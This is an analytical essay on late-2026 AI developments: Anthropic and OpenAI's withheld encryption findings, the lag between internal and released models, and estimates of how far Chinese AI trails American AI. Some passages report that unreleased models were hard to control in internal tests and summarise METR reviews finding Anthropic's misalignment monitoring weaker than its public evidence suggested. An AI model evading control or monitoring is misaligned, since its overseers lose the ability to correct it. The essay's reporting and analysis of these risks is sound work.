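Much internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has been publishing replacement "post-quantum" standards since 2024. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published research in which its unreleased models found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of those replacements.

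Outsiders could assess that result almost at once. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported two days later that independent cryptographers had read it and found that the method needed far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards' long-term security, but nobody needed to change anything that week.

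On Wednesday the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Its notice said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". But in a joint statement issued the same day, the NSA and two other agencies denied that the advances posed "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

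The NSA advisory and the joint statement can both be true. The joint statement rules out a threat that is both immediate and widespread, but the threat could still be immediate and narrow, or widespread and some years away. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggested that an attack might be barely practical, so that only a few organisations could afford it for now. The NSA was also writing for people who guard state secrets, while the joint statement seemed meant for the general public. An expensive attack matters a great deal to people guarding state secrets but hardly at all to ordinary bank customers.

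Delay also matters less than it seems, because a rival can record encrypted messages today and read them once it can decrypt them. The NSA wrote that adversaries were already doing this. A ministry that must keep secrets for twenty years has an urgent problem even if nobody can break its encryption until 2030.

The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms, or make clear whether it meant a discovery that was already public. Some early coverage linked the warning to Anthropic's published research. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) described the advisory as following from that research. A careful reader could have doubted this, since the NSA was telling people to move to the same standards that Anthropic had studied. But many readers didn't know what those standards were, and the NSA could have prevented the confusion by adding a sentence of clarification.

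Others overstated the news. The next day, Tangermann (2026) ran a story headlined *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, although the NSA had not said that anyone had broken a widely used system.

### What the bitcoin price showed

Bitcoin owners had particular reason to worry. The signatures that prove who owns a coin use elliptic-curve mathematics, one of the families of encryption that the discovery might affect, and the network has no central operator to order an upgrade. On Thursday 3 December, bitcoin fell almost 14 percent before recovering to about $54,300, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that the price was below $41,000 by early Saturday and that the bank Standard Chartered had halved its forecast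 for 2027 to $100,000.

Bitcoin's price is a poor guide to what investors thought of the discovery. Saturday's low was about half the 4 November price, which implies that bitcoin traded at roughly $82,000 on that date. It closed at about $59,600 on the Tuesday before the NSA's notice, so more than half of the fall came earlier. Rumours that AI had cracked common encryption had circulated for days and may explain some of that earlier fall, but investors were also watching interest rates. The 31 percent drop after Tuesday does not mean that investors saw a 31 percent chance of disaster, because someone who thinks the mathematics is sound may still sell if they expect others to.

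### Confirmation from Britain and the companies

On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "there has been a discovery" and that it was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that he called it "not in the same ballpark" as the research Anthropic had published on Monday. It concerned different algorithms in current use, which he would not name. He saw no immediate threat and expected the problem to remain a matter of national security, beyond the reach of criminals.

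On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the NSA had been referring to their findings (Anthropic, 2026). They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

| Subject | What the companies disclosed | What they did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Researchers at each company found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models | How much of the work the models did |
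| Reach | Some of the encryption that protects the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | The names of the algorithms |
| Nature | The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | The methods |
| Timing | "In recent months", with a prompt report to the government | The exact dates |
| Danger | No immediate threat to the public | The computing power an attack would need |

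The first row leaves unclear how much of the work the AI models did. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that unreleased models found the weaknesses, but the companies themselves wrote that researchers found them while testing models. The companies' statement could describe a model that produces a new attack from a one-line request or one that helps a team of expert cryptographers for two months. Those are very different capabilities, and anyone who wants to judge how capable the models are needs to know which it was.

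### Is there a finding?

The companies had a commercial interest in being believed, because a finding like this advertises the strength of a model that customers cannot yet buy. They also used the statement to defend testing what their models can do to encryption, and readers could not examine the evidence behind that defence.

But the episode also had drawbacks for the companies. According to VandeHei, the administration had asked them to pause this line of work, so telling the government about it invited restrictions. The NSA also announced the discoveries before the companies did, and sooner than they had expected, which isn't how a firm would normally arrange publicity.

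Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up the planned switch of their own systems to post-quantum encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027. A company is unlikely to do this for a finding it knows to be baseless. Still, both would have had to switch eventually. Google had already set a target of 2029, and the deadline for federal agencies is 2030, so the new date only requires them to do the same work a few years early. A promise to switch also demands little of a company until it carries it out. Outsiders will be able to check part of the switch, because anyone who connects to a public website can see which encryption it offers.

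The strongest evidence comes from people who had been briefed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his company had been told of something and that it was "a big deal". Valsorda also noticed that the NSA now accepted a mixture of old and new encryption that it had previously advised against, apparently because that mixture was the quickest to install.

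These witnesses are not independent, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Suppose an outsider starts at even odds that the discovery is real and thinks an agency is nine times as likely to vouch for a real discovery as for a mistaken one. Three separate checks would raise the odds to 729 to 1, but if two of the agencies were repeating what the third told them, the odds would be only 9 to 1.

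The true figure is probably much nearer the high end, because a mathematician who has the argument can check it line by line without trusting its author. Both the NSA and the NCSC's parent agency employ many people able to do that. American analysts who vouched for an estimate of Soviet missile accuracy, by contrast, were relying on a judgement about instruments they had never seen. An outsider could reasonably be almost certain by 5 December that the companies had found something real.

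### How far does it reach?

Reviewers can be less confident about how much the discovery matters. They can check that a shortcut exists, but they have to estimate what it would cost to use on a full-sized system, how soon someone could improve it and who could afford it. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That belief is a projection, and people with full access to the evidence have made badly wrong projections before.

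Within hours of the notice, without having seen the discovery, Valsorda concluded that a common class of elliptic-curve encryption was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He inferred this from which algorithms the NSA told people to look for in their systems and which it accepted as stopgaps. The stopgaps included RSA, an older and equally common method.

Prince seemed to contradict this when he told people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The Financial Times then reported, citing two unnamed people, that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard form of RSA used in online finance, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The simplest explanation is that Prince was telling people what it was prudent to assume, not what the companies had found. American agencies did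 something similar in 1960 when they dated the Soviet missile's entry into service "for planning purposes". Readers may also have given Prince's warning more weight because part of it was secret, as the secrecy heuristic would predict.

The actions of those who knew of the discovery give some indication of the danger. If Anthropic and OpenAI thought a rival could read their traffic that week, they would be unlikely to settle for finishing in mid-2027 unless they could not go faster. If they thought the danger was ten years off, they would not hurry. The NCSC, which also knew of the discovery, kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. These choices suggest an attack that is expensive now and could get cheaper within a few years, but they do not give a more precise date.

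On 7 December AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarised a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the weakness was in elliptic-curve encryption. If that is right, Valsorda's deduction was correct. According to the same report, Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November, but VandeHei dates the private talks between the companies and the government to the summer. Both accounts may be right if the companies reported progress before they had a result, but this can't be settled without the dates the companies are withholding.

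"Largely reproduced" is also somewhat at odds with the companies' statement that they found the weaknesses separately. If OpenAI's researchers knew nothing of Anthropic's result, two teams reached it within weeks of each other, and a third may not be far behind. If they had heard that Anthropic had found something, their success is weaker evidence of how easily a team without that hint could do it. Either way, their success makes the finding more credible.

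### The case for withholding

A company can often release a fix for an ordinary software flaw within days, but encryption takes much longer to replace, and some equipment has it built in for its whole working life. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic, which left the rest without it. If the companies had published their methods on 5 December, attackers could have started work immediately, while many defenders would have needed years to replace their encryption. No later upgrade could have protected messages that a rival had already recorded. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work, and publication would have given China the methods without any theft.

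This is a strong argument for keeping the methods secret, but it depends on other people not finding them soon. The companies undermined that assumption when they defended their testing. They pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If adversaries will make them anyway, secrecy can only delay the threat. A delay can still be useful, because a year would let Anthropic and OpenAI finish their own switch, along with anyone else who started at once.

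The case for hiding the algorithms' names is weaker. People who run computer systems need to know what to replace first, and The Rupture Brief points out that without a name each of them must judge alone how urgent the problem is. A foreign intelligence service can read the NSA's advice at least as well as Valsorda can, so withholding the names probably hid more from a hospital's IT department than from a rival state. Official confirmation would still have helped attackers, as knowing that an atomic bomb would work helped Soviet physicists. A team that is certain where a weakness lies will not waste months looking elsewhere. But the government and the companies had already given away much of that advantage by announcing that a weakness existed.

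The exact dates seem less useful to an attacker. They might reveal which model was involved, or how long the government knew before it warned anyone. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how quickly the models' mathematical ability is growing or how long the companies had that ability before the public heard about it.

Future findings may be even harder to learn about. On 7 December, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused their cryptographic work, and that the NSA was considering rules that could require security clearances for such research and let the agency see the results first. More qualified people inside the government might then check each finding. But researchers with clearances would need permission to speak, and the public might not get even the few facts that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 5 December.

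## Forecasts of AI progress made without sight of unreleased models

Outsiders heard about the cryptographic findings because the NSA and the companies chose to announce them. Companies say much less about most of what their newest models can do, so AI forecasters generally work from models they can test, plotting the scores of released models against time and extending the line.

### Drawing the line

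Epoch AI, a research group, combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch sees the index rising faster from early 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a more concrete unit, which it calls a model's 50 percent time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

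According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, models in early 2028 could do tasks that take a person about six months. The essay suggests that such models could roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies, and that models would soon reach broadly human level and pass it in 2028 or 2029.

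The last step in that forecast depends on models the public may not have. A company can use a new model for its own research long before releasing it, so extrapolating from released models may give too late a date for the speed-up.

### How a release lag bends it

As a hypothetical example, suppose that ability doubles every four months inside a company and that the public sees each advance six months late. Six months is one and a half doublings, so outsiders underrate the company's best model by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the lag stays constant, they still get the rate of progress right. They can correctly forecast what the public will be able to use next year, but they will date every internal milestone six months late.

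If the lag changes, outsiders also misjudge the pace of progress. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the lag grows from two months to six over a year. At the start of the year, the public sees what the company could do two months earlier, and at the end it sees what the company could do six months earlier. Outsiders have seen eight months of progress in twelve, so they count two doublings instead of three and infer a doubling time of six months.

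| Release lag over the year (illustration) | Doublings the public sees | Doubling time outsiders infer | How far they underrate the best model at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 6 months | 3 | 4 months | 2.8 times |
| Grows from 2 to 6 months | 2 | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Shrinks from 6 to 2 months | 4 | 3 months | 1.4 times |

If the lag grows by g months every month, outsiders infer a doubling time equal to the true one divided by 1 − g. In the second row, g is one-third, and 4 divided by two-thirds is 6.

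The error grows when forecasters extrapolate. After a year in which the lag grew from two months to six, they would predict a sixteenfold improvement over the next two years. If the lag then stayed at six months, released models would improve 64-fold, four times the forecast. If the lag kept growing at the same rate, the forecast would be right about released models, but the company's unreleased models would by then be about eleven times better.

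If companies stopped releasing better models, g would be 1 and public scores would go flat, however fast internal models improved. Slower training could also flatten public scores. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing one kind of training to improve safety. If public scores level off in 2027, outsiders may not be able to tell whether progress has slowed or the lag has grown.

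### What is known about the lag

Acharya and Delaney wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an August 2025 essay, that each of the major models had spent months inside its company before release. Their main example was an OpenAI model that had just reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems and would not be available to the public for months. Companies spend part of this time on safety testing. But Acharya and Delaney also pointed out that a model good at AI research is worth more to a company if its competitors can't use it, and warned that the gap between internal and public models could widen.

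The best measurement of the gap between public and unreleased models comes from early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the best public models had a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR thought the internal ones were probably at 16 hours or more. The 80 percent time horizons were about 1.5 hours for public models and 3 to 4 hours for internal ones. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the internal models were ahead by at least six weeks of progress on the 50 percent measure and by three and a half to five months on the 80 percent measure.

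A machine-generated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, adds that as of 19 May no internal model METR had seen was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones. The summary is a weak source, but its claim is consistent with a lag of a few months. "Publicly documented" is also a looser standard than "released", because by then Anthropic had published results for Mythos Preview without letting the public use it.

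Under METR's arrangement with the companies, any of them could have dropped out without METR telling anyone, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. Readers therefore can't tell from the figures which company was furthest ahead.

By August the companies were holding some models back. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of the risk that people would use it for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it planned to release Astra widely but limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. The lag before public release would therefore be longer for hacking than for everything else, so a single number can't describe both.

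Anthropic disclosed that month that it had an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and for generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives scores of 62.8 percent for Model 2 and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 on a measure of how well they could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. When a model is never released, outsiders have one less data point for tracking progress, although the lag between internal and public capabilities is still finite if a later release matches it.

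Sometimes a published result reveals an unreleased model. In November 2026, Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which two computer scientists had posed more than fifteen years earlier. The proof implies that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and that Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Aaronson, one of the two who posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that long-open problems across mathematics were now "dropping like flies".

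The proof is real and anyone can check it, but it shows only a minimum for what the hidden model can do. Readers can't tell from it how often the system fails on problems of this kind, how much the startup's own software contributed, or whether a released model could have done the same. An outside company was running the model, so unreleased models aren't necessarily used only by their developers.

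### More than two dozen unnamed sources

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen unnamed sources described the debates inside the companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some wanted to keep future ones for internal use only. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

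People inside the companies can correct outside estimates because they have seen the models. They may also be franker in private. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when they talk to the press. If Coxon is right, public statements make the models sound less alarming than the people building them believe they are.

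Unnamed insiders can also push estimates too high. An employee who is frightened by a model has more reason to talk to a reporter than one who finds it mildly better than the last. Some of the sources wanted companies to stop training new models, and a dramatic account helps that cause. Financial interests could also inflate their accounts, as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The two dozen sources are weaker evidence than two dozen independent witnesses would be, because they are colleagues who have seen the same test results and heard the same arguments. Their phrase "far more powerful" is also too vague to use in a forecast, since it could mean twice the time horizon or twenty times.

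But some of the evidence is public. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Those results make it hard to dismiss the sources as alarmists.

METR found a modest gap between released and unreleased models in March, Anthropic called Model 2 only slightly better than Mythos 5 in the summer, and by November insiders were describing a large gap. If all three were right, the gap widened during 2026, and a trend line fitted to that year's released models would understate the pace of progress. This conclusion is tentative because the three judgements used different measures and only METR's included time horizons.

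### What METR concluded from evidence the public could not see

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, which covers Mythos 5 and Model 2. One section argues that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, poses little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic left some evidence out of the public version but let METR read the internal one.

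METR published its review of that section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards would stop them. They doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

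This was a change of mind about safeguards, so it doesn't show that outsiders underestimate what the models can do. But if people are safe mainly because the models are limited, that protection will weaken as the models improve. The review appeared three months after the date it covered. If the time horizon grows tenfold a year, it would have grown by about 85 percent in that time.

Two weeks later, METR published further reviews based on much wider access. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying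 that the evidence could help other AI developers. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

In an earlier review, further evidence had the opposite effect and made outsiders less worried. In May METR (2026) wrote that, going only by the evidence in Anthropic's February report, it would probably have rejected the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. It accepted the claim because of evidence that came from people using the model after its release rather than from secret information. This evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

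### Forecasts and outcomes

Acharya and Delaney gave METR's figures from August 2025, a time horizon of about two hours for GPT-5 and a doubling time of roughly seven months. Extending that trend to early March 2026 gives a time horizon of about four hours. METR's estimate for the best public models at that time was about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. The extended trend was too low by a factor of three and fell below the bottom of METR's range.

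Secrecy cannot account for much of this difference, because both figures describe public models. If developers had begun releasing models sooner after building them, public progress could have looked faster than it was. But that delay would have had to shrink by about eleven months to explain a sixfold rise in seven months on its own, and nothing suggests that it was ever that long. Progress sped up, though a change in METR's set of tasks may explain part of the difference.

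Forecasters made a larger error in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at about 2 percent and the specialists at about 9, but models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 during the forecasting tournament but didn't release it until March 2023. Forecasters who had seen it might have raised their estimates, but GPT-4 was poor at olympiad problems. Most of the progress that proved them wrong came after the tournament, so access to unreleased models in 2022 would not have revealed it.

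Measurement is a bigger problem than the lag between internal and public models, at least in METR's figures from early 2026. The top of the range for the best public models is twelve times the bottom, a difference equal to about 13 months of progress at tenfold a year, while the lag was perhaps five months. METR also corrected its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, a change equal to about one month of progress. Reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, so the longest time horizons are probably too high.

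Another objection concerns the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that when METR separated its messier, more realistic tasks from the rest, no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. Those were earlier models, and performance on the messier tasks may be improving just as steadily from a lower starting point. But anyone who takes a 12-hour time horizon to mean that a model can do 12 hours of any programmer's work will expect too much of it, much as the Air Corps's scores in clear weather misled people about bombing in cloud. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that by June 2026 METR could not measure the time horizon of a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

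Secrecy and poor measurement are sometimes hard to separate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview was far ahead of the earlier trend, but Todd reports that outsiders put the same model on trend. They disagree partly because Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index, probably with a larger set of internal tests. Developers may also optimise more for their own tests than for other people's, which would make the jump look bigger. Outsiders could settle much of the disagreement if they could run those tests.

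### Whether the laboratories forecast better

People inside a laboratory see new results before outsiders do, but they have not necessarily predicted them. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote after the olympiad result that staff at leading laboratories usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but that this result had surprised many of his colleagues. Mills likewise reports that the breakthroughs of late 2026 shocked researchers at both companies.

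Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That had not happened for programmers in general by September, but Amodei said in October that it was true inside Anthropic. If so, his forecast was roughly right for his own company, which he could observe directly, but wrong for other places, where people adopted the tools more slowly.

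Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. It is slightly too early to judge that forecast. By Mills' account, internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field as of November, but that is a higher standard than Anthropic's.

Laboratories also find it hard to measure what they can see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In its February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

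A laboratory's advantage should probably be greatest in short-range forecasts. In the earlier illustration, ability doubles every four months and the lag is a steady six months. Suppose that both the laboratory and outsiders wrongly believe that ability doubles every six months. Outsiders' forecasts of what the public will be able to use in six months will be too low by a factor of 1.4, while the laboratory's will be right because it already has the model. For a forecast two years ahead, outsiders will be too low by a factor of 4 and the laboratory by a factor of 2.8, because the laboratory has seen only the first six months of that progress and must forecast the other eighteen using the same wrong doubling time.

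## Estimates of how far Chinese AI is behind American AI

Forecasters have to estimate how far Chinese developers are behind American ones without seeing unreleased American models. Estimates published in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to ten months. Most of them concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, so missing evidence cannot explain the whole range.

### The DeepSeek surprise

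On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company less than two years old, released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned step by step, as OpenAI's o1 did. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) reports that few Westerners outside the AI field had heard of the company six months earlier, but that within a week of the release its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) puts the resulting loss in American technology shares at $1 trillion.

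DeepSeek's ability was only part of what investors had underestimated. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that a publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) had reached R1's score 130 days earlier. DeepSeek was therefore still more than four months behind, but it had caught up quickly. Using a related index, yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, estimates that the company's previous model, V3, was 9.8 months behind when it came out in December 2024.

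R1's cost was the bigger surprise. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes a January 2025 analysis of how R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 from. That figure excluded earlier experiments, and outsiders could not check it by examining the weights. Later in 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's models and found them behind American ones on both cost and performance. The initial reaction to R1's low cost was therefore probably exaggerated.

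DeepSeek was evidently willing to give away a strong model, R1, but nobody could tell from the weights whether this was a business decision or part of a government plan.

Secrecy had little to do with the surprise. DeepSeek had published V3 about a month before the shares fell, and anyone could have tested it, but most investors seem to have paid no attention.

### Two months or eight

When a company publishes a model's weights, Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well on an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. That lag was 64 days when the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Measuring at release therefore gives the smallest figure.

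CAISI estimated a much larger lag for an earlier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. DeepSeek reported that V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI borrowed its method from exam marking. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). It then finds the values that best fit the results and puts them on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

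The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. V4 almost matched Opus 4.6 on graduate-level science questions, with 90 percent against 91, and slightly beat it on competition mathematics. But it scored 44 percent against 60 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, and 46 against 63 on a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders had seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

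Developers may have trained on the public test questions, by accident or on purpose, or tuned their models to that kind of test. Private tests avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check whether they are fair. CAISI reduced the risk of bias by choosing its tests before it saw the results.

The pattern appeared again in June, when the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, then six months old.

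*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by AISI, the British government's testing institute, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of task a model can complete.

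The largest press estimate of the gap in late 2026 is a forecast. Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight and closed models, general index | About 3 |
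| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4–7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6–7 |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Chinese and American models, forecast | Up to 9 |
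| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

Several rows compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. This matters less than it might, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka found that the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. But these comparisons leave out Chinese models whose weights are private.

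### Turning scores into months

People who agree on the scores can still disagree about how many months Chinese AI is behind, depending on which models' release dates they use to convert scores into time. Epoch AI (2026) puts the average gap in early 2026 at eight points on its index, or four months. It compares those eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

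The scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, which was eight months old, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. Some of the uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, so the gap between two models is better known than either score. Still, one model's score isn't enough to tell whether the lag is three months or six.

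The apparent trend depends heavily on the starting date. According to yaroslavvb, the gap was widest in December 2024, with V3, and had shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the narrowest gap in January 2025, with R1. China therefore appears to be catching up if the count starts with V3, but may appear to be falling behind if it starts a month later.

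Extending such a trend is even riskier. In June 2026 Doubleword's *Prediction* forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December. Raschka's measurement of 93 days is from that same day. The Doubleword post averaged the lag across 18 benchmarks and found it almost flat at just under five months. In coding, though, the gap had fallen from 15 months to one or two.

Some estimates give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8 percent below the best American model, which amounted to a lag of three months. On mathematics tests where every leading model scores above 90 percent, a 3 percent gap could mean a much longer lag.

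### Test scores and real work

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 produced the most extreme claims. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of designing web pages and other user interfaces. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline. It also reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had written that K3 overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. Raschka puts the gap at 95 days.

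A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

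Both results can be right, because a model can design excellent web pages and still be poor at attacking software. The government testers also switched off some of the safeguards on the American models, so they measured what the models could do rather than what the public could use them for.

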